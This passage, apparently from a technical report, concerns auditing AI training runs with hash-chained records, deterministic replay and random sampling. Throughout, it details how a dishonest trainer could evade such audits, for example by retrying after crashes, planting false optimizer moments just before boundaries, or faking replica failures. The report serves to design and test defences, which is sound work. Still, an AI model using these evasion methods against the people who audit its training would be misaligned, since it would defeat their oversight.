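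Some problems will need a human decision, such as which batches to skip. The trainer logs the decision before restarting, to distinguish it from unreported data selection. The entry gives the starting record, the numbers of the skipped batches, any other change, and the reason. The batch count in the next record includes the skipped batches but the update count does not, so the difference between them is public. The plan can cap the total number of skipped batches, with a separate cap for each data source to protect the most important sources.

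If the trainer kept the state from before the loss spike, an auditor can check the reason for abandoning the branch by replaying its steps to see whether the loss jumped. The auditor can also inspect the skipped batches, since the data order identifies every sequence in them. The final claim then covers the committed dataset minus a known list of batches. The decision to skip them still leaves a weaker claim than a fixed rule would, as does a learning-rate cut made by hand.

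At ByteDance, a non-urgent code change waits for the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, so that one restart can both recover the run and install the new code. The trainer should log the recovery and the code change as separate records in the chain. If the new code is only meant to run faster, the trainer can repeat some old steps with it and check that the hashes match. If it changes even the rounding, it is a new step function and needs a declared transition.

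### How a dishonest trainer can use crashes

Every restart creates an opportunity for a fork, since the trainer can continue from the same record more than once and keep the result it likes best. If each attempt independently has a chance q of giving the trainer what it wants, the chance that at least one of r attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ʳ

| Chance per attempt (q) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 828 attempts |
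|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 56% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The last column uses the number of interruptions expected at Meta's rate in a 90-day run on 32,000 GPUs. A trainer with that many genuine crashes could hide many deliberate ones among them.

The formula applies only if the attempts can differ. If the data order, seeds and arithmetic are fixed, each attempt gives the same result and a trainer gains nothing by crashing. A new seed at each restart would make every attempt a fresh draw. Non-deterministic arithmetic would too, though the differences start out tiny and may not affect anything the trainer cares about. Discretionary changes, such as skipped batches, are more dangerous because the trainer can aim them at a particular result.

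Crashes can also defeat an audit that samples steps during training. A trainer who learns that the verifier has selected a false step could stop the run before answering, then try again. Liu and Sharma prevent this by allowing one registered attempt per run and rejecting any run that stops early. But that rule would also reject almost every honest run on thousands of GPUs, so it needs an exception for crashes. A crashed run could resume from its last committed state, as the same registered run, if the trainer still answers every check the verifier selected in the abandoned steps. The trainer must keep enough data to answer those checks, and any check it can't answer counts as failed.

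### Keeping track of attempts

An append-only public log makes it hard to rewrite the history of a run. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The log is a Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that today's version contains all of yesterday's entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design whose proofs take only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. Anyone who receives two incompatible versions signed by the operator can show them to others as evidence of cheating. *VCT* (2026) applies this technique to records of chatbot conversations.

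A training run may fork for legitimate reasons, such as the repair at step 9,000 or a planned branch for lowering the learning rate. The log must be a single sequence that lists all the submitted branches, so that every reader sees the same set. However, it contains only what the trainer submits, so a trainer with a copy of the state from step 10,000 can try other continuations on a second cluster and log only the best.

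Numbered attempts help if the trainer has to register each one before it starts. A reader who sees attempts 1, 2 and 4 knows to ask about attempt 3. Regular entries also limit the time available for secret attempts. At 20 seconds per step, 437 steps take 2.4 hours, so a five-hour gap between entries would be long enough for two attempts on the same machines. Extra machines would remove that limit. Legitimate repairs can also take hours, so a gap is only a reason to ask questions.

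A cap on restarts for the whole run is hard to set because it would have to allow about 828 in the 90-day example, enough for a trainer to find a one-in-a-thousand result more often than not. Limiting the attempts from each record works better. With a record every 100 steps and a failure every 2.6 hours, an attempt to reach the next record fails about 19% of the time. By chance, five failures in a row from the same record would happen about once in 90 days, while ten in a row would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening at all during the run. Real failures can be related, as when a bad machine stays in the cluster, so reaching the limit should lead to an investigation instead of automatic rejection. The limit also doesn't stop a trainer who needs only two or three tries to get the result they want.

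Keeping the abandoned branches lets an auditor compare them with the one the trainer chose. For a model with 7 billion weights, each saved state takes about 84 GB, so a trainer might keep one state per branch, plus the hashes and batch numbers for every logged step. An auditor can recompute the rest if the arithmetic is deterministic. But a crash can destroy the evidence, and a dishonest trainer can falsely claim that one did. Sending the hashes elsewhere during training prevents the trainer from inventing a different branch later, although losing a state may still prevent a replay from the middle of the branch.

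These measures cannot reveal an attempt that the trainer kept entirely secret. The best protection is to fix the recovery rule, data order, seeds and arithmetic in advance, so that a secret attempt could only reproduce the public one.

### Resuming on different machines

A run often restarts on different machines from the ones it crashed on. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, retrying without replacing machines or undoing code changes solved only 22.7% of failures. *Leto* (2026) cites a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes was enough in 73% of cases. Replacing a machine with an identical one need not change the result, but changing the number of machines usually does, because it changes the order in which the program adds up gradients.

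For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs keep more digits, but their totals can also depend on the order of addition.

In the main phase of the OPEN-1B run, each training step processed 288 small groups of sequences. With 48 GPUs, each GPU added up the gradients of six groups before the GPUs combined their sums, whereas with 32 GPUs, each would add up nine. The data could stay the same, since Donaghy and colleagues define one stream of sequences before dividing it among the GPUs. But the sums would round differently, and after enough steps the weights would visibly diverge.

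The trainer can avoid this by keeping the original layout as a set of virtual GPUs. The 32 real GPUs would compute the same 48 sums, each over six groups, and combine them in the original order. Some GPUs would do twice as much work as others, so the run would slow down. Donaghy and colleagues use the same idea to replay a step on a single machine, by working through the virtual GPUs one at a time. The boundary record should therefore specify the virtual layout as part of the step function. The slices of the optimizer state can move to different GPUs, since the record's encoding does not depend on which GPU holds each slice.

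Alternatively, the trainer can declare a new layout at a boundary. The weights and moments stay the same, but the hash of the step function changes. The plan should list the permitted layouts and say when to use each one, as it does for optimizer resets. Switching to a different type of GPU requires a similar declaration, unless the program makes all GPU types round the same way and draw the same random numbers.

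Salpekar and colleagues go further by letting the set of machines change during training. Their system divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. When one fails, the others continue training. The failed replica later copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step before rejoining. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the interruption from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. In smaller experiments, they found no significant effect on the final model.

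With this system, the step number no longer determines the batch. A replica that returns resumes at its own place in the data, so it trains on each batch exactly once, but later than planned. The step function therefore takes the list of active replicas as an input, and each boundary record needs a data cursor for every replica. A trainer could falsely report that a replica had failed to delay its data. With 16 replicas, the trainer can use up to 16 bits of choice at every step by selecting which ones take part, far more than it gets from occasionally restarting the whole cluster.

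The trainer can log the active replicas before each step, which shows the data order the run used but not whether the failures were real. To prevent the trainer from faking failures to choose the order, the program has to wait for the missing replica or have the others process its share of the batch. Both options lose some of the speed the system was built to gain.

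## Checking resumed segments by replay and random sampling

To replay part of a run, a verifier checks the saved state against the boundary record's hash, reruns the committed batches from that state, and compares the full resulting state with the recorded one. Different hardware may round the same sums differently, which is also a problem for a trainer who restarts on new machines. If the arithmetic is identical in the original run and the replay, comparing hashes is enough, and a difference of a single bit means that the record, the hardware or the replay is wrong.

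### Why a tolerance lets the model drift

When Xia and colleagues multiplied 16-bit matrices on a GPU and on an ordinary processor, between 0.042% and 0.195% of the results differed. A training step contains many such multiplications, and each uses the results of earlier ones. A verifier with different hardware can therefore only check whether the replayed weights are close to the recorded ones.

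Suppose the verifier accepts any weight within 0.00001 of its own result at each step. Rounding errors of that size have no preferred direction, so over 10,000 steps they would typically add up to about 0.001, if training did not amplify them. A dishonest trainer can push a weight by the full 0.00001 in the same direction at every step and still pass every replay check. This moves the weight by 0.1, which is five times the standard deviation of GPT-2's initial weights.

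Comparing only the ends of long intervals doesn't solve this, because two honest runs move further apart as they continue, so the tolerance has to grow too. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this reason and cite *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues' critique of an earlier replay system.

### Making different machines agree

Most training frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which makes a program produce the same bits every time on one machine. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, two types of machine can still produce different results. One cause is that they may add numbers in a different order. Another is that some chips compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the chip rounds once,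 but 0 if it first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02.

Apple's GPUs also replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. The random number generators differ too, so the same seed can give different numbers on each type of device.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let the trainer and auditor use different GPUs. Both compute at a higher precision than they need, then round at set points, which usually removes the differences caused by hardware. A difference remains only if a value lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. For example, if the trainer gets 1.00499 and the auditor gets 1.00501, rounding to two decimals gives 1.00 and 1.01. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method exactly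 reproduced the training of GPT-2 and an image network across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor should use the log only where its own value is also close to halfway, because otherwise the trainer could use the log to choose results.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) combines reproducible arithmetic with a way to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to several trainers and gets the correct result if at least one is honest. If two trainers report different final states, a referee does a binary search over the hashes of their intermediate states to find the first step on which they disagree. This takes 17 comparisons for 100,000 steps. A similar search within that step narrows the disagreement to a single operation, and the referee recomputes only that operation.

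The search needs bit-exact arithmetic, since two honest trainers would otherwise disagree almost immediately. Verde's library, RepOps, provides this by fixing the order of additions in every sum and the rounding rules on all supported hardware. The client's main cost is at least two complete training runs.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to RepOps by making the auditor's machine imitate the trainer's. According to Xia and colleagues, it reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The trainer can keep its fast multiplication routines, but the auditor has to do the same arithmetic on much slower hardware. Matrix multiplications are only part of a training step, so the trainer and auditor still have to agree on the other operations, including how the GPUs combine their gradients.

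Integer arithmetic would avoid the problem, because the order of addition does not affect an integer total. It would also let a verifier check a claimed matrix product C = AB quickly, by picking a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications instead of one matrix-matrix multiplication. A wrong product passes each check with probability at most 1/2, so it passes eight independent checks with probability at most 1/256.

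For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, Xia and colleagues did this check in 50 milliseconds, while recomputing the exact integer product took 47.9 seconds. But when they tried fixed-point integers for whole language models, numbers overflowed or fell outside the usable range, so they trained with ordinary floating-point numbers and deterministic GPU routines.

### What OPEN-1B recorded

Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps throughout the OPEN-1B run. They released the hash of every step's state, the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Although the weights were 16-bit, they saved and hashed both optimizer moments in 32 bits so that a replay could start from the exact values. Their record of the data position contains the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes over each source, the state of the generator that chooses the next source, and the tokens not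 yet placed in a sequence.

The release includes a program for replaying any step on one device, which can be an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU. In speed tests, a machine with eight GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second. At the same speed per GPU, a single GPU would take about 15 minutes to replay a 4.7-million-token step from the main phase, and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run.

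Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the audit among many people. If auditors chose steps at random, 81,000 audits would leave about 37% of the run's 80,957 steps unchecked. Covering every step this way would take about 960,000 audits on average, or 12 times the run's computation, so a coordinator should assign the work. An auditor also needs the state before each step, so with a checkpoint every 100 steps, auditing step 5,050 means replaying from step 5,000. Assigning whole 100-step intervals avoids repeating that work. The run would then need about 810 jobs, each taking one GPU about a day. The coordinator should give each interval to several auditors, because one of them might report a match without replaying the interval.

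The whole run produces a single final hash. This hash prevents Donaghy and colleagues from changing the records later, but only the replays can show that the records are correct. Their claim that the hash "definitively proves" they trained the model as declared is therefore too strong.

RepOps made training much slower. On six machines, an optimized PyTorch version of the model processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second. OPEN-1B did many of its multiplications in 8 bits, while the PyTorch version used 16. When both used 16 bits, PyTorch was 8.8 times as fast. Donaghy and colleagues say that this slowdown and limited resources restricted them to 400 billion tokens. OLMo 2 1B, the model they compare OPEN-1B with, trained on 4 trillion tokens and had a higher average benchmark score.

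### Replaying a fine-tune with ReplayAudit

ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues' system, avoids most of that slowdown by requiring the auditor to use the same type of GPU and software as the trainer. The table shows how much longer each step took when fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights.

| Sequence length | Deterministic GPU routines | Hashing the state | Committing and saving | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
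| 512 tokens | +13.2% | +0.35% | −0.15% | +13.4% |
| 1,024 tokens | +25.3% | +0.42% | +0.11% | +25.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | +49.5% | +0.26% | +0.02% | +49.9% |

The negative figure is measurement noise. Nearly all the extra time comes from the deterministic routines, so saving fewer checkpoints or hashing less often would barely reduce it. The routines did not noticeably affect the models. On models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the share of correctly predicted tokens stayed within 0.011 percentage points of the share under ordinary training. All 2,100 steps in the replay tests described earlier matched exactly.

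Each checkpoint contains the full training state described earlier, including the LoRA weights but not the original weights, which never change and are committed separately. For the 7-billion-weight model, a checkpoint takes only 61 MB, so the trainer can save one every five steps. Training all 7 billion weights would increase each checkpoint to about 84 GB, and saving one every five steps of a 100,000-step run would take 1,680 TB. Trainers therefore have to save checkpoints less often in ordinary pretraining.

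Xia and colleagues tested the full procedure on a 100-step fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, they planned three faults: a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After the trainer had sealed the records, the verifier drew ten steps, including 35 and 51. It accepted the first seven it checked, then rejected step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero but the replay gave 0.085. It stopped there, before reaching step 51. Separate, targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 rejected both.

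The verifier replayed 34 steps to check eight of the sampled ones because it had to start each check from an earlier checkpoint. This took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. Checking a tenth of the steps can therefore take much more than a tenth of the training time.

### Looking for unusual steps

A verifier might catch more cheating by concentrating its samples on steps with unusual values. Each record in ReplayAudit includes the reported loss and the size of the weight update. The verifier ranks the steps by how far the update size and the change in loss are from their medians. It takes 80% of its samples from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from the remaining steps.

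Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step fine-tunes in which five steps either used four times the declared learning rate or skipped the weight update. They ran each test with three seeds and calculated the chance that ten samples would include at least one of the five altered steps.

| Alteration | Altered steps in the top 15% | Chance with ranking | Chance without ranking |
|---|---|---:|---:|
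| Learning rate multiplied by four | 3, 3 and 3 of 5 | 64% in each run | 23% |
| Update skipped | 0, 1 and 0 of 5 | 5%, 30% and 5% | 23% |

The ranking helped find altered learning rates but usually made skipped updates harder to find. Timed audits of a model with 1.5 billion weights gave a similar result. Xia and colleagues sampled enough steps in each audit to have at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered one. For raised learning rates, ranking cut the audit time by 49% when there were five altered steps and by 67% when there were ten. For five skipped updates, ranking increased the time by 38%. Choosing these sample sizes required knowing which steps had been altered, which a real verifier would not know.

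The trainer supplies the values used in the ranking, so it can also make bad steps look ordinary. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reports at the altered steps with typical values, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%. The verifier then needed 92 samples for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 without ranking. Replaying an altered step would reveal the false report, but the ranking no longer helps the verifier find one. A verifier that expects deliberate cheating should therefore draw a substantial share of its samples uniformly from the whole run.

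### What each binding prevents

In another test, Xia and colleagues removed parts of the record one at a time to see which kinds of cheating became possible. They used a tiny two-layer model with integer arithmetic, so the results show how the checks work but don't measure detection in a large run.

- Without the hash of the training settings in each record, the trainer could swap the base model undetected.
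- Without the batch's link to the committed dataset, the trainer could use undeclared examples.
- Without the checkpoint's link to the sealed records, the trainer could forge the checkpoint for the last interval.

In a chain of segments, the last checkpoint of one segment is the starting state of the next, so a trainer who forged it could choose any optimizer moments for the next segment to start from.

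Another test shows why the verifier has to replay the steps leading up to a sampled one. In a 20-step run with a checkpoint every five steps, step 7 contained an invented update. An early version of the verifier did not replay these earlier steps, and it accepted forged evidence for steps 8 and 10. The current version replays from the checkpoint at step 5, including step 7, and rejects both.

The version of ReplayAudit that Xia and colleagues tested on large models does not yet include everything in their design. It draws samples with the verifier's own random generator instead of a public beacon. It checks the batches' hashes and positions, but not whether their examples belong to the committed dataset.

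### Checking steps during training

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, selects steps to replay while training is still running. It records the state before and after each step, then uses a random number to decide whether to replay it. It replays the step on the trainer's own machine, where the previous state is still available, so the trainer doesn't have to store a checkpoint for every step and the outside verifier only has to check the resulting record.

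Each record has separate commitments to the weights, optimizer state and batch, and the optimizer state needs a very fast hash because the system computes it at every step. For each tensor of moments, one round of the hash is:

h = sum of aᵣ × (Wᵣ ⊕ zᵣ), modulo 2³²

Wᵣ is the r-th value in the tensor, written as a 31-bit integer. The numbers aᵣ and zᵣ are random and hidden from the trainer, and aᵣ is always odd. The operation ⊕ flips the bits of Wᵣ wherever zᵣ has a one.

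Suppose a trainer substitutes a state that differs in one value. Flipping the same bits in the true and false values does not change the position of the lowest bit where they differ. Multiplying their difference by a random odd number then gives at least two equally likely results, at most one of which leaves the total unchanged. The false state therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2. If other values differ too, the same argument applies to any one of them. After T rounds with new random numbers, the probability is at most 2⁻ᵀ (about one in a million for 20 rounds), plus a negligible chance of breaking the ordinary hash that combines the results.

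The system hashes the output of one step and the input of the next using the same hidden numbers, so the two hashes match if the state is unchanged. The verifier checks at every step that they match. The system then discards the numbers, so nobody can later recompute the hash from a saved file. A trainer who may have to stop and reload the state therefore also needs an ordinary hash of it, as in the boundary record.

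Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a narrower matrix of fixed random directions and hash the result. A verifier can repeat this calculation on the released model. The narrower result loses some information, so a trainer could in theory change the weights without changing the hash. A replay therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight. If a hidden change affects a tenth of the weights, that comparison finds it a tenth of the time. If 1% of steps are replayed, the guaranteed chance of catching such a change is only 0.1%. In their tests on a model with 100 million weights, though, the hash detected every change they report from an attack designed to avoid it.

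When the system replayed 1% of steps, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system is much faster than the RepOps approach, partly because it replays steps on the same machine that ran the training, so the arithmetic does not have to match across different hardware.

However, the verifier has to trust software that runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that:

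- the trainer cannot alter, copy or imitate the hidden program that signs the records and draws the random numbers;
- this program correctly passes the weights from each step to the next;
- the verifier has the full starting state, including the optimizer's;
- the verifier allows only one attempt per run.

They obfuscate the program's code and say that a cryptographic proof of its execution could replace this protection. The program shares memory with the trainer's Python code, and they describe the protection between the two as "best-effort". To test the security, they gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a record, and it failed. They had no professional security audit, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that a skilled attacker would fail too.

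### When one false step is enough

If k of a run's N steps are bad and the verifier picks s different steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With a single bad step, the chance of catching it is s/N. If the verifier instead checks each step independently with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k bad steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

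| Bad steps | Ten samples from 200 steps | Each step checked with 1% probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 41% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 63% |

A 1% check is useful against cheating that needs many steps, such as training on a large amount of undeclared data. If 459 steps are bad, the check has a 99% chance of catching at least one. Liu and Sharma argue that a trainer can't practically keep retrying until the checks miss its cheating, because this would take about 100 full training runs. Their argument doesn't apply to a single bad step, which has at least a 99% chance of passing on the first attempt.

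If the chance of detection is low, penalties must be large to deter cheating. In a simple model from Xia and colleagues, cheating is not worthwhile if the penalty is more than (1 − P)/P times the gain, where P is the chance of detection. The penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain if P is 5%, and more than 99 times if P is 1%.

A trainer may need only one false step, since a single set of invented moments can move the weights almost anywhere. Suppose a boundary falls at step 5,000. The trainer computes that step's weights correctly but records false moments with them. The next segment starts from this record, so the join matches. Step 5,001 then applies AdamW correctly to the false moments and moves the weights to the trainer's target. Only step 5,000 is false. A verifier who replays step 5,001 from the boundary record will accept it, and a verifier who replays step 5,000 but compares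 only the weights will accept that step too.

The verifier is also least likely to check the last step before a saved state. Suppose the trainer saves the state every 100 steps, and the verifier selects 1% of steps at random and replays each from the previous saved state. Selecting any of the 100 steps after a saved state replays the first of them, so that step has a 63% chance of being checked. The last is replayed only if the verifier selects it, which happens 1% of the time. Every boundary has a saved state, so a falsified step is most likely to escape checking if it comes just before a boundary or another saved state.

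ReplayAudit partly covers this gap. Its verifier also replays the interval before a checkpoint to check the change in loss at the first step after that checkpoint. With ten samples from 200 steps, this raises the chance of catching a false last step from 5% to 9.8%. It would also catch the false moments in the example if the verifier selected step 5,001.

### Replaying the steps around every boundary

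A verifier should therefore compare the records at every join and always replay the steps on either side. The comparisons need no sampling because each involves only 32 bytes. For the replay, the verifier starts from a state saved before the boundary, runs up to the boundary and compares the full result with the record there. It then loads the record in a new process and runs at least one step of the next segment. Replaying the last step before the boundary reveals false moments introduced there, and replaying the first step afterward reveals a changed learning rate, the wrong batch or an undeclared reset.

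Take a run of 100,000 steps with 20 internal boundaries. The table compares the work needed for different checks.

| Check | Steps replayed | Share of the run |
|---|---:|---:|
| One step on each side of every boundary, with an extra state saved one step before it | 40 | 0.04% |
| Ten steps on each side, with an extra state saved ten steps before | 400 | 0.4% |
| The last 100 steps before each boundary and the first after it, with states saved every 100 steps | 2,020 | 2.02% |
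| A random 1% of all steps, with the previous state still in memory | 1,000 | 1% |
| A random 1% of all steps, with states saved every 100 steps | About 37,200 | 37% |

Replaying one step on each side of every join adds only 4% to the work of replaying a 1% sample whose starting states are still in memory. At 20 seconds per step, the added steps take about 13 minutes on the original cluster, compared with 23 days for the whole run. The check needs 20 extra saved states, which take up about 1.7 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. If the trainer does not save them, the verifier can start from the ordinary checkpoints and replay 2,020 steps, which takes about 11 hours.

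The figure in the last row of the table is high because the verifier has to replay every step from the preceding saved state to each selected step. If several selected steps fall in the same interval, one replay covers them all, but the verifier still replays more than a third of the run. A verifier who wants to replay only 1% of the run can select whole intervals instead of single steps. Every step then has the same 1% chance of being checked.

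Replaying the steps around boundaries does not protect the rest of the run. A trainer who knows the rule can put false optimizer moments at step 4,900 instead of step 5,000. Any sampling rule that replays a fraction f of the steps leaves at least one step with a chance of f or less of being selected, because the chances across all steps average f. A trainer who knows the rule can cheat at that step. To have a 90% chance of catching a single false step wherever it is, the verifier therefore has to replay at least 90% of the run.

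When one false step would matter that much, the verifier should replay every step or require a cryptographic proof of each. All 21 segments have committed starting states, so different clusters can replay them at the same time. With 21 clusters like the original, a full replay would take about 26 hours, though the total computation would still equal that of the original run. If the verifier doesn't have the compute for that, it can at least replay short stages in full. Replaying a final fine-tune of 500 steps, for instance, would add only 0.5% to the work of a 100,000-step run, but false steps in the earlier training could still go undetected.
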